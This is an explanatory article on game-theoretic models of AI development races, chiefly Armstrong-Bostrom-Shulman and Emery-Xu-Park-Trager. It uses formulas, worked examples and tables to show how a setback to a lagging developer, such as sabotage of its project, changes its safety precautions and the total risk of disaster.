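# How a setback changes a lagging AI developer's risk-taking: what race models predict

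## What a setback means in a model of an AI race

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which two or more developers, usually companies or states, compete to build a powerful AI system first. Each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions, but if the winner has taken too few, its system may cause a disaster. Economists and political scientists use these models to work out how much care competitors will take when they are afraid of losing. The models also bear on how a developer that is already behind responds when something pushes it further back.

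Slowing a rival's AI project is now under discussion as a policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence that rests on how easily states could sabotage each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to do this, from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, September 2026) reports on one such proposal aimed at China. Whether any of this would make the world safer depends on how the rival responds, since a year's delay would help little if the rival made up the time by skipping safety tests.

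In a model of an AI race, a setback is an outside event that lowers the capability, knowledge or speed of the developer that is behind (the laggard) and so widens the gap between it and the leader. The gap, written Δ in formulas, is the difference in capability between the two. For example, if a company is six months behind its rival and an attack on its computers wipes out half a year of its work, it is then twelve months behind. A flood in the data centre or a ban on chip exports would also count as a setback.

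### The parts that race models share

Each player in the race has a capability, which is how good it is at building the technology before it makes any choice about safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents each team's capability as a single number. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) puts each state on one of three levels of knowledge, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds up the speed at which each firm has worked so far.

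The models also assume a safety-performance trade-off, meaning that precautions reduce speed or capability. A developer chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every possible precaution). Armstrong and colleagues and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) both define performance as capability minus safety level. So a leader with capability 0.8 and safety level 0.5 performs at 0.3, and a laggard with capability 0.6 can overtake it by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, which brings it to 0.4. Without this trade-off, a setback would give no developer a reason to cut precautions. The trade-off is a standard assumption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts the one between computing power and safety among the field's familiar mechanisms.

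Being first also has to be worth something. In most of these models, the race ends when one developer wins. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Models with a winner need a rule that links performance to the chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck through a parameter called decisiveness (m). When m is high, a tiny lead almost guarantees victory, and when m = 0, performance makes no difference. A smaller prize gives developers less reason to cut corners, and how big the prize would be in reality is open to dispute. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a state that built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would not automatically gain geopolitical dominance,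 because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence.

The disaster harms everyone, including developers that took every precaution. In the simplest models, the safety level is also the chance that the winner's technology works without disaster, so a safety level of 0.9 means a 10% risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the real example of Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist who feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. He urged the US government to delay so that his colleagues could do more calculations, but uncertainty about Germany's progress created pressure not to wait. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk instead falls only on the developer that behaves unsafely, which removes one reason to worry about a reckless competitor.

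The remaining parameter is enmity, e, which measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for a developer. A developer gets 1 for its own safe victory, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues score the same outcomes as 0, −1 and −e, which is the same scale shifted down by one.

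### Equilibrium, and one choice or many

The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues describe how real competitors could reach one. A team cuts its safety precautions slightly, its rivals do the same, and the cuts continue until no team would gain from another. The equilibrium may not be a good outcome, because both developers may prefer a slow and careful race even though neither will slow down alone.

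Some races have more than one equilibrium, so the model does not give a single prediction. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Either all firms stopping or all firms continuing can then be stable, depending on what they expect each other to do. Stafford and colleagues face a similar problem and choose the equilibrium with the lowest chance of disaster, so their results describe a best case.

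Models also differ in how often the developers choose. In a static model, each developer picks a safety level once, and then the race is decided. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues use static models. A laggard six months behind and a laggard twelve months behind are then in two separate races, and the effect of the setback is the difference between the safety levels they choose.

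In a dynamic model, such as that of Stafford and colleagues or of Fudenberg and Koh, developers choose repeatedly as their positions change. The laggard may learn something and catch up, or the leader may pause. A setback moves the race to a different position, and play continues from there. This is closer to what people mean by delaying a competitor, but the mathematics is much harder.

### Four ways to respond

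A lagging developer that has just lost six months can gamble, that is, take more risk than it would at a smaller gap because it expects to lose otherwise. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people do this. In its experiment, participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

A lagging developer can also wait, staying in the race but holding back the dangerous version of its technology until it understands that version better or has caught up. Only a dynamic model can include this option, because a static model has no later date.

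Exit means that the laggard stops competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention developers that are far behind and "cede the prize", and older economic research on patent races studied how a large gap discourages the firm at the back. But a laggard usually quits outright only if quitting saves it something. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development has no direct cost and a paused firm can resume whenever it likes, so a firm saves nothing by leaving for good.

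Finally, the laggard may keep its old precautions, work as before and arrive later. In that case the setback simply gains time. Anyone who defends slowing a rival because it gains time is assuming this response, or waiting or exit, and needs a reason to rule out the gamble.

### The laggard's risk and the total risk

How recklessly the laggard behaves is one quantity. The chance that the race ends in disaster, whoever causes it, is another, and it is the one that matters to everybody else. If only the winner can cause a disaster, a short formula connects them:

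total disaster risk = (leader's chance of winning × leader's risk) + (laggard's chance of winning × laggard's risk)

where a developer's risk is 1 minus its safety level. Emery-Xu and colleagues build their own measure in the same way, by weighting each side's safety with its chance of winning.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two can diverge. Suppose the leader always keeps a safety level of 0.9, a 10% risk. The laggard can take its usual care, at a safety level of 0.8, or cut corners, at 0.5, which improves its chance of winning. Enmity is 1, so the laggard values only its own safe victory, and its payoff is its chance of winning times its safety level. Suppose that when it is six months behind, its chance of winning is 30% with usual care and 40% if it cuts corners. Usual care is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and cutting corners 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so it stays careful. The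 effect of a twelve-month gap on those chances depends on the technology, and the table shows three possibilities.

| Invented case | Chance of winning with usual care | Chance with corners cut | What the laggard prefers | Laggard's own risk | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind | 30% | 40% | usual care | 20% | 13% |
| Twelve months, still in contention | 5% | 10% | cut corners | 50% | 14% |
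| Twelve months, long shot | 2% | 5% | cut corners | 50% | 12% |
| Twelve months, hopeless | 1% | 1.2% | usual care | 20% | 10% |

The laggard does better by cutting corners whenever this multiplies its chance of winning by more than 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5). At six months, cutting corners multiplies the chance by only 1.33, so the laggard is careful. After the setback, it doubles a poor chance in one case and more than doubles it in the next, so the laggard cuts corners in both. In the hopeless case, cutting corners adds almost nothing, and the laggard goes back to being careful. The decision depends less on the laggard's chance of winning than on how much cutting corners improves it, which is hard for an outsider to know about a real developer.

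In both gambles, the laggard raises its risk from 20% to 50%. The total risk of disaster rises from 13% to 14% in the gamble where the laggard is more likely to win, but falls to 12% in the other. A reckless laggard that rarely wins adds little risk, because the careful leader usually finishes first. With these numbers, the race is more dangerous than before the setback if the laggard's chance of winning is above 7.5%, and safer if it is below.

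The result also depends on the other assumptions. If enmity is lowered to 0.5, the laggard that is still in contention no longer gambles, because a safe victory for the leader is now worth half as much to it as its own, and haste would put that at risk. In this example, it gambles only if enmity is above roughly 0.78. Even if the laggard does gamble, total risk depends on how the leader reacts. A leader with a twelve-month lead might relax and halve its own risk to 5%, which would reduce total risk from 14% to 9.5% if the chances of winning stayed the same. It might equally take more risk. Stafford and colleagues point out that a laggard willing to cut corners can push the leader into greater risks.

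The formula also leaves out any danger from the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues include it in an extension where the loser's precautions count towards overall safety. If both developers' precautions count equally, total risk in the example is the average of their individual risks, which is 15% before the setback and 30% after the laggard gambles, however rarely the laggard wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a laggard racing at full speed adds no danger of its own until it catches up with that firm.

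### Putting a setback into a model that has none

Most race models were not written to study sabotage. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss it, and Fudenberg and Koh mention it only when they review other people's proposals. Stafford and colleagues come closest, with a passage on whether outside countries should widen or narrow the gap between two great powers by helping one or hindering the other. To learn what such a model implies about a setback, one has to change a starting value, either by making Δ larger or by moving the laggard down a level of knowledge, and then solve the model again. The result should always be labeled as a calculation from the model, not a finding of the paper.

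These models mostly leave out how a laggard fell behind. Both dynamic models rely mainly on Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state of the race and not on how it got there. Under these strategies, a laggard that is twelve months behind because it lost six months to an attack acts exactly like one that was always twelve months behind. The static models don't represent the past at all. Anger at the attacker or fear of a second attack affects the laggard's behaviour only if the modeller adds it, for example as a higher level of enmity.

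## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model: who knows about the gap

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues with the first formal model of competitors who skimp on safety to build an advanced AI first. The model appeared in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2016 in the journal *AI and Society*. Its formulas are short enough to work out the effect of a setback by hand, and that effect depends heavily on who knows about the setback.

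Each team starts with a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Otherwise, the race is the simple one described earlier. The team with the highest score (capability minus safety level s) is certain to win, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with caution. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can skip every precaution and beat the strongest possible team that takes them all. If µ is 10, skipping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the range of capabilities, so it rarely changes who wins.

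### When both developers can see the gap

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The laggard is behind by Δ, so if the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by going below s − Δ. Its technology then works with a probability just under s − Δ, and that is its payoff. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value of a rival's safe victory. The laggard is indifferent between the two when

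s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, because the laggard would overtake it at any higher level. If Δ is larger than e, the leader chooses 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give only the leader's safety level. A laggard that is certain to lose never uses its technology, so its own safety level doesn't affect its payoff and the model doesn't determine it. Emery-Xu and colleagues determine it by adding some luck to the race and then shrinking the luck to zero. The laggard's level is then (1 − e)Δ/e, or s − Δ. This keeps the laggard just behind the leader, which stops the leader from taking any more care.

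Suppose enmity is 0.8, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the laggard's is 0.8. The gap is 0.2, so the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05. The leader always wins, so total disaster risk is 75%. If a setback cuts the laggard's capability to 0.5, the gap grows to 0.5, and safety levels rise to 0.625 for the leader and 0.125 for the laggard. Total disaster risk halves to 37.5%. The laggard's own risk also falls, from 95% to 87.5%, so the setback doesn't make it take more risk. To overtake the leader, the laggard would have to set its safety level below 0.125, which would give it a slightly lower payoff than the 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125 it gets by letting the much safer leader win.

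The setback reduces risk more when enmity is lower. At e = 0.5, the same loss of capability raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 1, and the risk disappears. At e = 1, the leader's level rises only from 0.2 to 0.5, and the laggard takes no precautions at either gap.

The leader's safety level is Δ/e, so reducing enmity raises it, as widening the gap does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If each developer pledges half the prize and values money given to those causes at 0.6 of money it keeps, the paper's formula gives an effective enmity of 0.5, down from 0.8. At the original gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level then rises from 0.25 to 0.4. For a setback to have the same effect, the laggard's capability would have to fall by 0.12.

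More strangely, the setback makes the laggard better off. Its expected payoff is (1 − e)Δ/e, which rises from 0.05 to 0.125 in the example, because a leader with a larger lead is less likely to cause a disaster that destroys everything. Elsewhere in the paper, Armstrong and colleagues dismiss the idea that a team could be better off with less capability, since it would then "voluntarily destroy part of their capability". With public information, a close laggard has that incentive. Real developers don't destroy their own capability to reassure a rival, which is a reason to suspect that this version of the model leaves out something important.

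### When each developer knows only its own capability

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but only the range of its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score. In a two-team race, a team with capability x therefore wins whenever its rival's capability is below x, which has probability x/µ.

If this team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its technology is less likely to work in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε × x/µ. The cut also lets it beat some rivals that are slightly stronger than itself. Each of those extra victories is worth s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. How many such rivals it passes depends on how tightly the scores are packed. If safety rises with capability at a constant rate k, scores rise at the rate 1 − k, so the team passes rivals whose capability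 exceeds its own by less than ε/(1 − k). The expected gain is ε × es/(µ(1 − k)).

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so x = es/(1 − k). Putting s = kx into this gives k = 1/(1 + e), and therefore

s(x) = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

Weak teams take less care because precautions matter to a team only if it wins, and a weak team seldom expects to.

With the same numbers as before, the leader's safety level is 1.0/1.8 = 0.56 and the laggard's is 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. A setback that the leader doesn't know about lowers the laggard's capability to 0.5 and its safety level to 0.28. This time the laggard takes more risk, and its own risk rises from 56% to 72%. Total disaster risk stays at 44% because the leader still wins and, unaware of the setback, takes as much care as before.

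This version fits an accident that the laggard keeps quiet, or an attack by a third party. A leader that sabotaged its rival itself would know that the rival had fallen back, and Armstrong and colleagues don't solve the case where one side knows more than the other. Presumably such a leader would take somewhat less risk, and the total risk of disaster would fall.

### Whether more information means more danger

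Armstrong and colleagues also solve a race in which no team knows even its own capability. They thought this was close to the AI research of their time, when groups knew their staff and funding but not how hard the problem was. With two teams, each wins half the time. If a team cuts its safety level s by ε, it lowers its expected utility by ε/2 but raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth es. Both teams therefore choose a safety level of µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. A setback that nobody notices does not change how much risk is taken, because both teams choose the same safety level.

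Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call it surprising that, across the three cases, the danger increases as teams know more. The table gives the total disaster risk for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
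| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. The effect of knowing both teams' capabilities rather than only one's own is less clear, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. Knowing both lowers the risk when µ is 1 and raises it when µ is 2. At an enmity of 0.8, the effect reverses at a µ of about 1.54.

When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes big risks when the second team is close behind. As µ grows, two teams become unlikely to be close together, but much more unlikely to both be near the bottom, so the danger falls more slowly when capabilities are public.

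These are averages, but a setback produces one particular gap. With an enmity of 0.8, a leader at 1.0 and a laggard at 0.8, total disaster risk is 44% if capabilities are private and 75% if they are public. After a setback drops the laggard to 0.5, the risk is still 44% if capabilities are private but 37.5% if they are public. Openness therefore raises the risk before the setback and lowers it afterward, with the change coming at a gap of 0.44. If this model captured everything relevant, someone who wanted a safer race would publicize gaps larger than that and keep smaller ones private.

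Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. The abstract of the 2016 version adds the condition "Should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis". Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the results persist only partly. In their model, public information is the more dangerous kind only when small leads nearly always decide the race.

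### A setback to the leader instead

A setback that hits the leader narrows the gap, at least at first. The table starts from the same two developers, with an enmity of 0.8.

| Event | Capabilities | Public: laggard's own risk | Public: total disaster risk | Private: laggard's own risk | Private: total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No setback | 1.0 and 0.8 | 95% | 75% | 56% | 44% |
| Laggard loses 0.3 | 1.0 and 0.5 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 72% | 44% |
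| Leader loses 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 97.5% | 87.5% | 56% | 50% |
| Leader loses 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| Leader loses 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 92.5% | 62.5% | 72% | 56% |

Slowing the leader makes a disaster more likely in nearly every version of this model. With public information, a loss of 0.2 puts the two developers level and makes a disaster certain, because neither takes any precautions. A bigger loss puts the other developer ahead and lets it take some precautions. The race is safer than at the start only if the old leader loses more than 0.4, which makes the new gap larger than the original 0.2. With private information, a setback to the leader always adds some risk, because whoever wins is less capable than the original leader was.

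Helping the laggard also narrows the gap. If the laggard copied enough of the leader's work to reach 0.9, total disaster risk with public information would be 87.5%, the same as if the leader had lost 0.1. With private information, the copying would leave total disaster risk at 44%, since the original leader would still win and would not know how close its rival was. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, argued that sharing source code and scientific results could make the race so tight that no developer could win while using a safety method that takes time.

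With public information, the leader's safety depends only on the gap between first and second place, so additional competitors limit how much a setback can raise it. Suppose a third developer with a capability of 0.7 joins the original pair. When the second-placed developer falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the third takes its place, and the gap grows only from 0.2 to 0.3. The leader's safety level rises to 0.375, compared with 0.625 without the third developer. A setback to the third developer alone would not change the leader's safety level.

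### What the results depend on

In the public case, disaster risk falls only because the leader notices its longer lead and uses it to take more precautions. If the leader's system were already finished at a safety level of 0.25, the setback would leave total disaster risk at 75%. The laggard could also recover in secret. Suppose the leader raises its safety level to 0.625 because it believes its rival's capability is stuck at 0.5, but the rival is really back at 0.8. The rival can then win the race with a safety level just under 0.425, and total disaster risk is about 57.5%, still lower than the original 75%.

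The model is also static, so the laggard cannot wait until it catches up, as it can in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

The leader must also be able to give up exactly as much safety as it takes to keep the laggard from overtaking. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can only pause, at a safety level of 1, or race, at a safety level of 0.85. They base the 15% risk of catastrophe from racing on surveys of AI researchers. Their model also allows a catastrophe to be worse than defeat and treats the capability the technology requires as uncertain. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that closely matched states will race. But they also find conditions in which the leader pauses, because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. In the Armstrong model with public information, the laggard never overtakes. Roussel and colleagues'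 paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but governments do often face a choice as crude as the one it describes.

Emery-Xu and colleagues object most to the model's assumption of a certain winner, which they call strong. The laggard's gamble does no damage in the private case because of this assumption. If luck played any part, the laggard would sometimes win, and its gamble could then do damage.

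The model also doesn't let anyone leave the race. If the laggard could quit, the leader would have no rival and would choose full safety. The laggard would then get 0.2, more than the 0.05 it gets by racing before the setback or the 0.125 it gets afterwards. But a laggard at 0.8 that only pretended to quit could beat a fully careful leader by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, and its payoff would be close to 0.8. The leader would therefore need some way to check that the laggard had really stopped. Emery-Xu and colleagues also fix who takes part. They suggest a version in which developers pay to compete and some prefer to stay out, and they note that most states have never started a nuclear weapons program.

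In this model, a loser's accidents do no harm. If both developers' precautions counted equally and their choices stayed the same, the setback would still reduce total disaster risk in the public case, from 85% to 62.5%. In the private case, it would raise the risk from 50% to 58%, because the laggard's lower safety level would count even though it loses. These figures are rough, since developers would choose differently if they knew that a loser could also cause a disaster.

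## Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model: when the better developer may lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the capabilities, safety levels and payoffs of the Armstrong model but give the weaker performer some chance of winning. Their paper appeared in 2023 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Conflict Resolution* and covers races between states for any powerful and dangerous military technology. A 2022 draft by Emery, Park and Trager, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same model to AI.

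### How luck enters the race

Each developer's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety level. The leader's chance of winning, P, is now

P = exp(m × k_leader) / [exp(m × k_leader) + exp(m × k_laggard)]

which economists call a logistic contest function. The parameter m is decisiveness. If m is 2, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning. The same lead gives 62% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race turns into the Armstrong model.

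Decisiveness, m, depends more on the type of research than on the developers. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology refines an old one. In the AI draft, Emery and colleagues link high decisiveness to a future in which powerful AI comes from running known algorithms on more computing power. If powerful AI depends on an undiscovered algorithm, a lead in resources matters less.

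Each developer's payoff adds up the two ways in which the race can end well:

leader's payoff = P × s_leader + (1 − P) × (1 − e) × s_laggard

laggard's payoff = (1 − P) × s_laggard + P × (1 − e) × s_leader

### Average risk under three kinds of information

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for the same three cases as Armstrong and colleagues. If neither developer knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose the safety level µ/(2e[F(µ) − F(0)]), up to a maximum of 1. F is the probability distribution of a developer's capability after luck has raised or lowered it. More luck makes F(µ) − F(0) smaller, so both developers take more care.

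If each developer knows only its own capability, x, its safety level is the integral of F(c)^e over all c up to x, divided by F(x)^e, again capped at 1. Without luck, this reduces to x/(1 + e), the formula from the Armstrong model. Weak developers still take less care than strong ones.

If both capabilities are public, the safety levels depend on the gap between them. For most values of m, no formula gives these levels directly, so they have to be computed numerically or worked out from the two conditions derived below.

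In all three cases, a more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because each precaution reduces a developer's chance of winning by more. The paper proves this for the first two cases. For public information, it proves only that risk is higher in a race without luck than in one decided by luck alone. In its simulations of that case, risk rises steeply with m, then falls slightly once m passes 20.

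Complete ignorance is again the safest case. The ranking of the other two depends on m. The paper's main figure, drawn for an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability µ of 1.44, shows public information as the safer kind while m is below 6 and private information as the safer kind above that. The draft's proofs include two points on either side of the switch. At m = 4, the average disaster risk is 36% with private information and 31% with public information. At m = 7, it is 45% and 47%. (The draft gives the enmity for these numbers as 0.2, which must be a misprint, because public risk would then be close to zero.)

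When luck matters more, developers gain less by cutting corners. The ranking changes because developers that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful, while weak developers that don't know how strong their rivals are respond more slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe public information as the more dangerous kind only under "high decisiveness", but a decisiveness of 6 is not extreme, since a developer with a performance lead of 0.1 then wins only 65% of the time. The switch point also comes from that one figure and would change with different values of enmity and µ.

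### A setback that both developers can see

The paper reports averages over every possible gap and does not work through a setback. The numbers that follow are calculations from its payoffs.

Suppose the laggard cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. It wins with probability 1 − P, and each of those victories is now less likely to go well, so it loses ε × (1 − P). Its chance of winning rises by ε × mP(1 − P). Each extra victory is worth s_laggard instead of (1 − e) × s_leader, which is what the laggard gets when the leader wins. In equilibrium the loss equals the gain, and dividing both by mP(1 − P) gives

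s_laggard − (1 − e) × s_leader = 1/(mP)

The same reasoning for the leader gives

s_leader − (1 − e) × s_laggard = 1/(m(1 − P))

Neither safety level can exceed 1. The right-hand sides show that a developer takes less care the more likely its rival is to win. A setback for the laggard makes the leader more likely to win, which pushes the leader toward care and the laggard toward risk.

This table uses m = 5 and an enmity of 0.9.

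| Gap | Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's own risk | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 30% | 64% | 40% |
| 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 20% | 65% | 13% |
| 1.62 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1% | 70% | 1% |

A setback makes the laggard take more risk, but the race still becomes safer. Falling from level with its rival to 0.52 behind raises the laggard's own risk from 56% to 64% but lowers the total risk from 56% to 40%, because the leader becomes much more careful and the laggard wins less often. The laggard's own risk also rises only modestly, and at a gap of 1.62 it is 14 percentage points higher than at a tie.

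The two conditions can be combined to show that this is not a quirk of the numbers. As long as the leader is below full safety, the chance that the winner's technology works is

[P/(1 − P) + (1 − P)/P + 2(1 − e)] / [m × e × (2 − e)]

The first two terms add up to 2 when the developers are level and to more than 2 otherwise. Their sum grows as P rises, so the total risk falls whenever the gap widens.

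In the example from the Armstrong model, enmity is 0.8 and the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5. When the better developer was certain to win, this setback cut total disaster risk from 75% to 37.5%. With m = 5, it cuts the risk from 47% to 33%. The reduction is smaller because luck already makes the close race much safer. The laggard's safety level barely changes, from 0.45 to 0.44.

Without luck, the laggard in that example was better off after its own setback. With luck and m = 5, the setback slightly lowers its payoff, from 0.25 to 0.24. In very decisive races, a setback again leaves the laggard better off. With m = 20 and an enmity of 0.9, its payoff is 0.06 when it is level with the leader and 0.10 when it is 0.93 behind.

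### When the setback makes the laggard more careful

A setback also makes the leader safer, so losing to it is less bad and the laggard has less reason to take risks to avoid losing. In a very decisive race, this second effect can outweigh the first.

When the laggard is hopelessly far behind, P is almost 1 and the leader takes every precaution. The laggard's condition then gives a safety level of (1 − e) + 1/m. When the developers are level, both conditions give 2/(me). The first number is smaller than the second, so that the laggard far behind takes more risk than the laggard that is level, only if

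m < (2 − e)/(e(1 − e))

With an enmity of 0.9, the limit is about 12. If m is below about 1.1, both developers take every precaution at any gap and nothing changes. The limit is 7.5 at an enmity of 0.8 and 6 at 0.5. At an enmity of 1 there is no limit, because the leader's victory is then worth nothing to the laggard, however safe it is.

With m = 20, which is above the limit, the laggard's behavior looks different:

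| Gap | Laggard's safety level, m = 5 | Laggard's safety level, m = 20 | Total disaster risk, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 81% |
| 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 52% |
| 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 11% |

A small setback still makes the laggard slightly less careful. A larger one makes it more careful than when it was level with the leader, though its level of care is still low, at 0.15. The laggard's choice changes little in either race, and the fall in total risk comes mostly from the leader.

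Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as a technology matures and researchers learn what works. This suggests that a laggard would be more likely to gamble after an early setback than after one near the finish. The laggard acts on its own estimate of decisiveness, though, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states may have private views about how decisive a race is.

### Two cases in which a setback adds danger

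A wider gap does not always lower total risk. If luck matters a great deal, a race between equals can be perfectly safe, and a setback to one of them can make it risky. With m = 2 and an enmity of 0.9, two level developers both take every precaution, because cutting corners would gain them too little. If one of them falls 0.78 behind, it cuts its safety level to 0.77 and still wins a quarter of the time. The leader can't compensate, because it already takes every precaution. Total disaster risk rises from zero to about 6%, then falls again if the gap grows still larger. At this enmity, widening the gap can raise total risk only if m is below about 2.9.

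The other case is a setback that the leader doesn't know about. Suppose two equal developers each know only their own capability, and one of them has an accident that it manages to hide. It becomes less careful, as weak developers do when information is private. The leader changes nothing. Since the laggard sometimes wins, total risk is higher than before, whatever the size of the setback. It drifts back toward its old level as the laggard's chance of winning disappears but cannot go below it. (If the laggard was already some way behind when the accident happened, the total could go either way, because a reckless developer now wins less often.)

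An attacker who wants to make the race safer would therefore need the leader to find out about the damage.

### When the loser's tests are dangerous too

In the models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let each developer run risky tests before the race is over. The safety of the outcome becomes γ times the winner's safety level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, so only the winner matters when γ = 1 and both matter equally when γ = 0.5. In the AI draft, Emery and colleagues suggest that γ would be close to 1 if someone suddenly discovered the algorithm for transformative AI while everyone else's systems were still fairly harmless, and closer to 0.5 if progress were gradual and the loser's systems were almost as powerful as the winner's.

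In all three information cases, risk rises as the loser's share grows, for two reasons. The loser is usually the weaker and less careful developer. Precautions also become a public good. Part of the benefit of a developer's care now goes to its rival, so each has less reason to be careful.

For public information the paper reports only simulated averages, which don't show what happens after a setback. Solving the model again with m = 5 and an enmity of 0.9 gives these values:

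| Loser's share of overall safety | Total risk, gap 0 | Total risk, gap 0.52 | Total risk, gap 0.93 | Laggard's safety level at the same gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 40% | 13% | 0.44, 0.36, 0.35 |
| 25% | 66% | 58% | 45% | 0.34, 0.19, 0.11 |
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 62% | 0.24, 0, 0 |

The extension removes most of the fall in total risk but, at least with these numbers, does not turn it into a rise. With equal shares, a setback of up to 0.49 does not change total risk. The laggard cuts its safety level by half the gap and the leader raises its own by the same amount, so they perform equally well. Each still wins half the time, and the average of their safety levels stays the same. At a gap of 0.49, the laggard takes no precautions.

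Only a very large setback reverses this. Once the gap exceeds about 1.4, the laggard takes full precautions and the danger disappears. It can no longer expect to win, so causing an accident would only ruin the leader's victory, which it still values a little.

Whether a setback reduces risk thus depends heavily on γ, which nobody has measured for AI. A laggard whose unfinished systems can do serious harm is a bigger worry than the basic model implies, and slowing it down would improve safety much less.

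### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four races, one for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap. They say it can explain how laggards behaved in several of these races, but the model fits less closely than they claim.

Their example of a hidden, large gap is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. In 1961 it learned that it had about 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This fits the prediction that a developer takes more risk if it thinks it is weak and can't check whether it is. But building more missiles is different from taking fewer precautions with a new technology, and the paper distinguishes races to accumulate weapons from the races it models.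 The timing also fits poorly, because most of the buildup, from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 in 1965, came after the United States had discovered it was ahead.

The details of this story also changed between versions. In a manuscript from August 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so developed their missiles more slowly. The published article says instead that the Soviet leaders hoped to convince the Americans to give up. Because the model fits both accounts, neither is much of a test of it.

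The paper's example of a large, public gap is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to race. The paper also mentions the technology they received under the treaty and the retaliation they risked by racing, and either could explain their choice without the model. The model also doesn't allow a competitor to stay out of the race, as these countries did. The paper's table lists the laggard's risk as low when the gap is large and public, but in the calculation above, with m = 5 and an enmity of 0.9, the laggard's own risk is higher than in a close race, even though total risk is lower.

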